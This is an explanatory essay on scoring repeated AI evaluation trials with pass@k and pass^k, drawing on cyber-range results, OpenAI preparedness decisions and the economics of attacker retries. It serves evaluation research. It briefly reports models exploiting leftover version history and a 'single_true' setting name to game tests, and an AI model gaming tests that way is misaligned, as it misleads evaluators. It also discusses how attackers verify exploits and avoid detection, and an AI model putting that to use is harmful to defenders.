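# Measuring Dangerous Capabilities and Safety Properties over Repeated Trials

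## What is counted when a model is tested many times

In an AI evaluation, a developer or an outside evaluator gives a model a task and grades what it does. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended software. Others test for safety properties, such as whether an agent (a model that acts through tools like a browser or an email account) avoids leaking confidential files. A model may pass on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times and need a way to turn mixed results into one number.

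Two common summaries are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k succeed. One proposal is to report pass@k for dangerous capabilities and pass^k for safety properties. Whether that is right depends on attackers and on how people use the model, but much of the question is arithmetic.

### Why the same task gives different results

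A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely token. Two runs from the same prompt diverge as soon as they pick different tokens.

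A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load, which the user can't see. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can decide which one is picked.

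Changing the batch size rarely changes a given token, but it often changes some part of a full answer. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 steps, first with each prompt alone and then in batches of 32. The chosen token changed 62 times (0.19%), always where the top two candidates were nearly tied. Running the prompts alone a second time changed nothing. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of the written answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Fine-tuning cut this share to 38.1%.

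Such differences grow larger with agents, because each action affects the agent's next input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check each fix. They ran every agent configuration ten times on the full set. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs, and setting the temperature to 0 did not help. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

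Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, sending each request to each model 20 times with different temperatures and random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random sampling). A second model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so an evaluator who sent it only once could have recorded any of the three results. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling, and models of this size may be less consistent than the largest current ones.

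### Tasks, trials and what counts as success

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome it produces. If a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

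"Success" here means only that the trial met the grader's criteria. Writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is a success in a hacking test, while declining to write it is a success in a refusal test. The evaluator chooses which outcome to call a success, and much of what follows depends on that choice.

The per-trial rate, written p, is the probability that a single trial on a given task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as a fixed but unknown number for a given task, agent and grader. Outcomes can vary between repeated trials even though p stays the same. A new model, a new set of tools or a stricter grader gives a new p.

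An evaluator may use p to learn about a capability or a propensity. A capability is what a model can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, or what the model "tends" to do, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts it. What a model can do and what it tends to do may differ. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that can assign staff to jobs optimally but has a gender bias, and so keeps producing worse assignments than it could.

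A capability may also stay hidden until someone looks for it properly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, calls a model capable of a task if prompting or a modest amount of further training can get the model to do it. By this definition, a dangerous capability is something a model can be brought to do that could cause severe harm, however rarely it does so unprompted.

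A safety property is a claim that a model will not do a harmful thing under stated conditions. Software engineers use the term similarly, for the requirement that a defined bad state never occurs. Because no test runs forever, evaluators use "no failure in k trials" as a stand-in for "never".

### The two formulas and how to estimate them

Suppose that a trial succeeds with probability p and that the trials do not influence one another. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, and k trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success, so

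pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and, since k successes in a row have probability p multiplied by itself k times,

pass^k = p^k

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. The difference between them grows quickly as k increases. If a model succeeds in 5% of trials, the chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so pass@10, the chance of at least one success, is about 40%. Pass^10, the chance that all ten trials succeed, is 0.05^10, or roughly one in ten trillion.

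Pass@k comes from research on program writing. Chen and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its automated tests. Chen and colleagues' own paper, on Codex, made the metric standard. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one program each, and 70.2% in an experiment with 100 programs per problem. For three of the problems, the paper lists single-program success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a single program will almost always fail, but the formula gives a 39% chance that at least one of 100 programs will be correct.

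Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a newer measure, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (2024) for customer-service agents, which had to handle returns and flight changes for a customer played by another model. The request and the database stayed the same from trial to trial, and only the wording of the conversation varied. The researchers thought pass@k suited finding solutions where good checks exist, as in programming, but they wanted to measure "reliability and consistency". The best model they tested solved about 61% of retail tasks on one trial, but only about 25% when all eight trials had to succeed.

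Both formulas assume independent trials. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment because Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials. The formulas also apply to one task at a time. When p differs between tasks, putting the average p into the formula gives a wrong answer, so evaluators compute the metric for each task and then average the results.

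There remains the problem that nobody knows p. An evaluator who has run n trials on a task and seen c successes might simply use c/n in its place. Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased estimate of pass@k, too low on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Their remedy is to count groups of trials. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Then the unbiased estimates, which Yao and colleagues give side by side, are

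pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only failures, and the fraction in the pass^k estimate is the share that contain only successes. Chen and colleagues prove the result for pass@k with a sum over the binomial distribution, but a shorter argument also works. Each group of k trials has probability (1 − p)^k of being all failures, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k. The same argument gives p^k for successes. The method needs at least k trials; Chen and colleagues ran 200 per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

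If a model succeeds in 7 of 10 trials and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the trials. One of these groups consists only of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five groups consist only of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Using 0.7 in place of p would have given 97.3% and 34.3%. This shortcut is equivalent to drawing from the ten trials with replacement, which allows the same trial to count more than once and makes groups of all successes or all failures look more common than they are.

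*Pass@k vs Pass^k*, an explainer by Phil Schmid (2025), still uses the shortcut (c/n)^k for pass^k, although it uses the unbiased formula for pass@k. In its example of an agent with 70 successes in 100 trials, the shortcut gives 34.3% for pass^3, close to the unbiased estimate of 33.9%. With 7 successes in 10 trials, the shortcut would be about five percentage points too high.

### One event, two labels

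Now consider a harmful act that a model commits with probability q in any one trial. An evaluator who labels the act a success, as in a test for a dangerous capability, will find that it occurs at least once in k trials with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. That is pass@k for the harm. An evaluator who labels the absence of the act a success, as in a test of a safety property, has a per-trial success rate of 1 − q, and all k trials are safe with probability (1 − q)^k. That is pass^k for safety. The two always add up to one:

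pass^k (safe) = 1 − pass@k (harmful)

The probability that a model never fails in k trials is one minus the probability that it fails at least once, so an evaluator can report either figure without losing information. This holds even if the trials influence one another, because any set of k trials either contains a failure (a harmful act) or does not. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a failure (0.999^1000) and a 63% chance of failing at least once.

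So the proposal to use pass@k for dangerous capabilities and pass^k for safety properties applies the same standard to both. Each metric depends on whether a dangerous event happens at least once in k trials, which counts as a success under pass@k and a failure under pass^k. The table shows this for a model that commits the harmful act in 5% of trials.

| What the evaluator labels a success | Per-trial rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
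|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful act | 5% | 40% | practically 0% |
| Safe behaviour | 95% | practically 100% | 60% |

The 40% and 60% figures describe the same fact. The two extreme figures come from pairing a metric with the wrong label, and both make the model look harmless.

Pass^k can hide a dangerous capability. If a model produces a working exploit in half of its trials, someone who makes ten attempts will almost certainly get one, but the model's pass^10, the probability that all ten attempts succeed, is only about 0.1%. That figure would be the relevant one only if the harm required all ten to succeed, and how much reliability real misuse needs is disputed.

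Pass@k, in turn, hides failures of a safety property. An agent that leaks a confidential file on half of its runs has a 99.9% chance of being safe at least once in ten runs. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) scored real results both ways. The benchmark has 110 office tasks in which a harmless request leaves room for a harmful mistake, such as a calendar entry that tells the whole company about an employee's performance problems. Each of four models attempted every task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe.

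Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe on all five attempts in 23.6% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%. Under pass@5, which requires only one safe attempt, the figures rose to 46.4% and 51.8%, putting DeepSeek's model ahead. The order changed because pass@5 gives full credit for tasks with both safe and unsafe attempts. By subtraction, these made up 42.7% of the tasks for DeepSeek's model and 22.8% for Gemini. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 72.7% of tasks safe on all five attempts. Li and colleagues also report this result as at least one violation on 27.3% of tasks.

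These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary office work, because the initial tasks were ones on which an earlier model had misbehaved in two runs out of three. The grading was also imperfect. The model that judged the attempts agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time, and under the all-five rule one mistaken verdict of "unsafe" fails the whole task. However, the change in ranking comes from the scoring rule alone, because the attempts and verdicts were the same.

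The estimation error from the previous section affects both metrics. Using c/n in place of p makes pass@k too low on average and, by the identity, makes the matching pass^k too high. When pass@k counts harmful acts, this understates the chance of at least one harmful act and overstates the chance of none, so both metrics tend to make the model look safer than it is.

Common descriptions of pass@k and pass^k assume that success is desirable. Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one, which is fair when the task is fixing software bugs. If success means a working cyberattack, pass@k is the cautious figure and pass^k the reassuring one. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu describe pass@k as whether retries can rescue the task, which in an attacker's case means whether retries can make the attack succeed.

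Anthropic's guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents where consistency is essential. It says the choice "depends on product requirements", and its examples are coding tools and customer-facing agents, where the grader counts as success what both the developer and the user want. The guide does not discuss dangerous capabilities. An evaluator applying its advice to them has to consider who would benefit from one success, which is the person misusing the model. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model scores 0% even on pass@100, the task is usually broken. This warning matters more for dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator who misses the fault may report the broken task as evidence that the model is safe, while a product team would lose some time.

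## Why one success in many tries can show a dangerous capability

Someone who wants to break into a computer doesn't need a model that succeeds every time, because they can run it again after each failure and use the one attempt that works. If a model succeeds in 5% of trials and the attacker can pay for 60 of them, the chance of at least one success is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60). This is the main argument for reporting pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k trials, when a capability is dangerous.

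### Knowing which attempt worked

Retrying helps an attacker only if they can tell a success from a failure. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and one is a working exploit. An attacker who can test all 100 will find it, but one who can't test them has to pick blindly and has a 1% chance of choosing it. So pass@k gives the chance of success for an attacker who has a verifier (any easy way to tell a successful attempt from a failed one), while the per-trial rate gives the chance for an attacker who has none.

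Hacking suits this strategy because it is easy to tell whether an exploit works. The attacker can install the target program on their own machine and test every candidate there, so the eventual victim sees none of the failures. Evaluators also rely on this clear result for grading. ExploitGym, one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that family of models, has 869 tasks, each built on a known software flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into an exploit, run it against a remote machine and bring back a secret string that the machine generates during the test. The string is practically impossible to guess, so a model that returns it has almost certainly broken in. Success is much harder to check for other harms. A person following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to learn whether they work.

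A verifier that makes occasional mistakes is much less useful when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of an attacker's attempts at an exploit work, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 working exploits and about 50 useless ones. The attacker is still better off than without the verifier, since about one in six accepted attempts works, compared with one in a hundred of all attempts.

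Grader mistakes can distort pass@k more than an average, because a single wrong "success" marks the whole task as solved. A grader that wrongly accepts 5% of failures has a 40% chance of accepting at least one of ten failed attempts. Wrongly rejecting successes lowers the score and can hide a capability. Between its July and September 2026 reports, OpenAI had to repair the grader for SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in the JavaScript engines of web browsers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grader could not accurately trace a crash to its cause, so OpenAI added a second agent to audit each solution.

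### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One genuine success under fair conditions shows that a model has a capability, however many other runs fail. A few failures are only weak evidence that the model lacks it. If a model succeeds in 20% of runs, a single run will miss the capability 80% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time (0.8^10). The table gives the chance of seeing no successes, assuming independent runs.

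| True success rate | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

An evaluator needs 14 runs to keep the chance of seeing no successes to 5% or less if the model's true success rate is 20%, and 59 runs if it is 5%.

The true rate in the table is also the rate for one setup, and the evaluator's setup is rarely the best possible. A developer may have a few weeks to test a model before release. Users then have months to improve the prompts and tools, and anyone who steals the model can train it further. The evaluator can partly correct for this by reading the failed runs. Some failures have trivial causes, such as a tool that crashed, a refusal that a little training would remove, or an agent that submitted its answer unchecked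 with most of its budget unused. The evaluator can fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical point, have no obvious fix and should still count as failures.

Evaluators have reason to permit many attempts even for harms where a real attacker would get only one, because extra attempts are an easy substitute for elicitation that nobody has done yet. A model that succeeds once in ten runs today may succeed in most of them after some months of work on its prompts and tools, so counting the one success provides a safety margin. Where separate attempts make little sense, a milder option is to let the model draft several answers and submit the best or most common one.

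### From three runs in ten to every run

Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this margin is worth having. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how the model starts with no passwords and has to steal some, move between machines and reach a protected database. The whole attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

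AISI gave each leading model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10. If GPT-5.5's true success rate was 20%, it had an 11% chance of failing all ten runs, and AISI would have had to report that the model couldn't complete the range. Counting steps gives some protection against this kind of bad luck, because a model that often completes most of the steps is visibly close to finishing.

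By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The post also lists GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 instead of 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In July, OpenAI published AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 7 of 10. Each sample is small, but together they point to a real rise in a few months.

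Results changed faster on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed it every time. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range and never reached the rest. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

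AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

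When every run succeeds, pass@k, pass^k and the plain average are all 100%, so it doesn't matter which one an evaluator reports. They differed in April, when Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones gave an estimated pass@10 of 100%, a pass^10 of zero and an average of 30%. Of the three, pass@10 was the best guide to what leading models could do by the end of the year.

### How OpenAI ruled Critical out, then in

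OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sorts models by hacking ability. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called VulnLMP to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was below this level. The model attacked real, widely used software, including browsers, in campaigns that lasted several days and followed many leads in parallel. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. To get credit, the model had to produce an effect that OpenAI could reproduce and confirm through a channel the model did not control. GPT-5.6 Sol found credible memory flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete one.

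VulnLMP puts the retry argument into practice. OpenAI gave the model far more computing time than an ordinary test would and let it pursue many lines of attack. But OpenAI does not report how many attempts the model made, so it is hard to say how rare a success VulnLMP could have caught. OpenAI also concluded that the model searched broadly enough but was held back by poor judgement about which leads deserved more work. If so, repeating the same campaign would have helped less than the pass@k formula suggests. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and for some targets this model's chance may have been close to zero.

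Within two months, OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on its next model, Astra, which was still in development. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It had not yet concluded that Astra had the capability, but it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had the capability.

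The most direct evidence came from a few long runs. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, and they supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working browser exploit. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reports no success rate for these runs, but an evaluator doesn't need one to show that a model has a capability.

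The security company Irregular also tested Astra for OpenAI and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra failed all seven challenges that Irregular classes as Elite. These failures show that Astra has limits, but they don't invalidate its successes in OpenAI's own tests. They are still relevant to whether Astra is Critical, because the definition of Critical includes the word "many" and one lucky exploit would not meet it. OpenAI based its decision on results from two different targets and a set of benchmarks.

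### Pooling what several runs achieved

ExploitBench, one of those benchmarks, goes further than pass@k by combining partial progress across runs. It has 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 16 milestones for each. The first milestone is reaching the faulty code, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. In July OpenAI ran each model five times per flaw and counted every milestone that at least one of the five runs had reached. It then divided the count for each flaw by 16 and averaged the results over the 41 flaws.

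Suppose one run leaks a memory address and another writes to memory. The pooled score includes both, though no single run did both. This overstates what an attacker would get from five separate runs. But it may be accurate for an attacker who feeds the results of one run into the next, which is a sensible way to look for exploits.

By September OpenAI had adopted a slightly different rule, in line with the benchmark's public leaderboard. If any of the five runs executes arbitrary code, OpenAI now credits all 16 milestones for that flaw. This is pass@5 for the final goal, with partial credit when all five runs fall short. OpenAI notes that the new rule and changes to its test systems raised scores slightly.

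GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high, because Astra had probably read about some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and exploited that instead. The verifier correctly counted this as a success because the code did run, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would do against software with no published flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

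### The twenty-sided die

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that a large enough k can make anything look capable. Brooker gives the example of a twenty-sided die. If rolling a 20 counts as a pass, the die scores 99.4% at k = 100, even though each roll fails 95% of the time. People who get one good result from ten tries don't feel well served. Brooker would prefer that people use pass@k rarely and justify it each time.

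This complaint is convincing when it is about products. But an attacker is like someone who needs a single 20 and may roll 100 times, so 99.4% is the right number for them. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. An automated search for exploits meets the last two conditions, though its tasks are far from simple. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes a similar point about FrontierCyber, its set of challenges on real software and devices. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates there were low, but each success meant it had broken into a widely used product.

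As the die also shows, repeated tries can succeed without any skill, and this is still a problem from the attacker's point of view. Someone guessing at random on a test question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A pass@10 of 94% on such a test is no evidence of skill, so a pass@k figure needs to be reported with a chance baseline, the score that random guessing would get with the same k.

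Blind guessing almost never produces a working exploit, so the useful baseline here is what an attacker could already do without the new model. Fuzzers, ordinary tools that feed random inputs to a program until it crashes, find many crashes without AI, which is a good reason for VulnLMP to give little weight to a crash. An older model can also serve as a baseline. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 had already discovered the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and concluded that the newer model had not crossed a new threshold.

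### Choosing k

The usual reply to Brooker is that the evaluator must fix k before the test, based on how many attempts an attacker could make. Otherwise the choice of k can decide the result. A model that succeeds in 2% of trials has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%. A developer who wants to avoid costly safeguards could report the 2%, and a company selling the model to security teams could report the 87%.

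Prices are a starting point for choosing k, the number of tries. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run on its ranges with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download. An attacker with $1,000 could buy 11, 21 or 840 runs, respectively. Using the same k for all three models would treat very different threats as equal.

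Cost per success combines price and reliability. If each run succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average to get one success, so the expected cost is the price of a run divided by p. Suppose the $85 model succeeds in 20% of runs and the $1.19 model in only 0.5%. The first costs $425 per success and the second $238. An evaluator who ran each model ten times would probably see the expensive one succeed at least once and the cheap one fail every time, and might well overlook the cheaper threat.

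Evaluators have begun to publish the cost of a successful solution. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that a success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, if tokens cost the same for both models. On Zero Energy, Constantin reports a median cost of $429 for a solution by GPT-6 Astra and $168 for one by GPT-6.2 Astra. If evaluators set k, the number of attempts, to what an attacker can afford at release, it will be too small once prices fall.

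Attackers range from teenagers to intelligence agencies, so no single budget is right for choosing k, and a curve of pass@k against spending is more informative than one point on it. Ten runs aren't enough to plot the whole curve. To say anything about the attacker with 840 runs, an evaluator would have to run hundreds more or make assumptions about the success rate.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. AISI's 100 million tokens are enough for one long run or for 40 runs at the 2.5 million limit it sets on some shorter tasks. A long run contains many retries, because an agent can go back and try something else when one approach fails. When GPT-6 Astra attacked the browser, it could use up to 64 subagents, or helper copies working in parallel, and all of their work counted as one run. Fixing the total number of tokens is sounder than fixing the number of attempts. OpenAI comes close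 to this with SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering programs without their source code, where it reports pass@4 together with the tokens used in all four trials. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks with about a quarter as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%.

Both money and the risk of detection can limit retries. An attacker looking for flaws in a downloaded program can fail thousands of times in private. Inside a company's live network, the first clumsy attempt may set off an alarm that prevents a second. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its ten runs represent an attacker whom nobody is watching. The right k for a guarded network may be close to one, however large the attacker's budget.

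## Why misuse may require success that can be relied on

The case for pass@k is weaker when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. It may waste months of work or alert the victim. The attacker may also overlook the failure and build the next step on it. In these cases, pass@k overstates the danger, and the per-trial rate is a better guide.

### When failures alert the victim

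OpenAI reasoned this way when it scored CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The model gets only a general description of its goal and has to probe each application from outside, without the source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and reported pass@1, the average success rate.

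OpenAI's experts considered these flaws fairly straightforward, so the company wanted to know how consistently the model could exploit them. OpenAI said consistency affects how much a successful attack costs and whether the attacker can evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts. It used the same method for GPT-5.6 in July, for the same reasons. By September the scores were too close to the maximum to be informative, and OpenAI retired the test.

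A simple model shows how much detection can matter. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and ends the campaign in failure with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. For an attacker who never gives up, the chance of getting in before the defender notices is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If nobody is watching, d is zero and even a model with p = 5% gets in eventually. If one failure in five raises the alarm (d = 20%), the 5% model's chance of getting in before the alarm is raised falls to 21%, while a model with p = 50% still has an 83% chance. Pass@60 would be 95% for the weaker model and nearly 100% for the stronger one, so it would hide most of this difference.

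Pass@1 doesn't fully measure consistency, though. A model that always solves half the challenges and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does a model that solves every challenge half the time. Pass^3 would be 50% for the first model and 12.5% for the second. An attacker who gets one try at a randomly chosen site has the same chance with either model, but the difference matters to an attacker who has to break into a particular site.

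OpenAI did not apply the detection argument to all its hacking tests. For GPT-5.5 it also used 15 simulated networks, and the model passed a network if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 4% of trials has about an even chance of passing. One of the networks temporarily locks the agent out if it sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this network, but it could have done so after being locked out in 15 of the 16 trials. A real defender who saw those 15 intrusions would probably have changed the network before the last one.

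Reporting both the number of tasks solved at least once and the average success rate avoids having to choose between them. Irregular does this for CyScenarioBench, its set of long hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 tasks at least once and GPT-5.5 solved 7, but average success rose from 9% to 26%. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the number solved at least once similarly rose from 6 of 10 to 9 of 10, while average success rose by 32 percentage points to 59%. Most of the progress was in reliability, which would matter more to an attacker on a guarded network than the extra tasks.

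The detection argument is weaker when attempts are spread across many targets or many attackers. Many criminals don't care whose website they break into, so they can try each of a thousand sites once and no single victim sees a pattern. Similarly, if sixty people make one attempt each, the chance that at least one gets in is the same as for one unwatched attacker who makes 60 attempts, even if every failure leads to an arrest. Pass@1 describes the risk from one attacker against one alert target, but a government worried about the whole country needs a larger k.

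### When errors compound

Many harmful projects consist of steps that each have to work before the next can begin. OpenAI made this argument about a test of protein-binding prediction, which it used as a rough proxy for skill in biological design. The model had to work out which of five very similar proteins would attach to a given target. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one of them did.

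In July OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 30% for the test, based partly on a survey of 20 experts. A score above it would have been evidence that the model had reached the Critical level in biology, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI reasoned that biological experiments are costly and that "errors compound across steps", so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. It expected a real change in capability only when the success rate at each step was fairly high.

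By this reasoning, 30% is a surprisingly low threshold. Someone who must complete ten steps, with a 30% chance of success at each and no retries, will finish about six times in a million. They would need about a 93% chance at each step to have an even chance of finishing. A threshold of 30% makes sense only if the attacker can repeat failed steps, or if few of the steps are this hard.

The scoring also fitted the argument poorly. In April the threshold was 50%, but OpenAI reported the results as pass@4. A model can reach 50% on pass@4 with a success rate of only 16% per try, which is far from reliable. A model that knew exactly one protein was correct could pick one at random and be right 20% of the time. Four independent guesses would then give a pass@4 of 59%, enough to cross the April threshold with no knowledge of biology.

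OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had inferred that there was one correct answer, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". It retired the test in September, partly for this reason. None of the reported scores came close to either threshold. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

These scores were also a poor guide to how the models' designs performed in laboratory tests. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models attached to their intended targets, for five different targets. Designing a protein is a different task from picking one out of five near-identical candidates. A designer can submit several candidates and keep whichever work, so a model that is bad at predicting which will work may still be useful.

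### How much retries help in a long project

The same idea applies to a whole project if the attacker can check each step before moving on. With m steps, up to r tries at each and a success rate of p per try, the chance of finishing is

(1 − (1 − p)^r)^m

The part inside the outer brackets is pass@r for one step. It is raised to the power m because all m steps have to succeed, as all k trials do in pass^k. If the attacker can check only the finished result, they have to repeat the whole project after a failure, and the chance of at least one success in r full attempts is 1 − (1 − p^m)^r. The table compares the two cases for a ten-step project, assuming tries are independent.

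| Success rate per step | One try at each step | Five full attempts, checked at the end | Up to five tries at each step, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.003% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 35% | 88% | practically 100% |

If each step has a 50% chance of success, checking every step raises the attacker's chance of completing the project from near zero to 73%, with at most 50 tries at single steps. An attacker who could check only the end result would need about 1,330 full attempts for the same chance.

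Whether those 50 tries are practical depends on how long each one takes. If a try is a ten-minute hacking step a model runs by itself, all 50 take a little over eight hours. If it is a two-week experiment, they could take almost two years. The choice of metric should therefore depend on how well success can be checked and how quickly a step can be retried. When checks are good and retries are quick, pass@k is the right measure for each step. When either condition isn't met, the per-trial success rate matters more, and small differences in it have large effects on the whole project.

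OpenAI uses a similar argument to design its safeguards. It assumes that a novice trying to cause biological harm would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of protection. Refusals and account bans make each retry harder. These measures work less well if the attacker can switch to a model that anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring its use.

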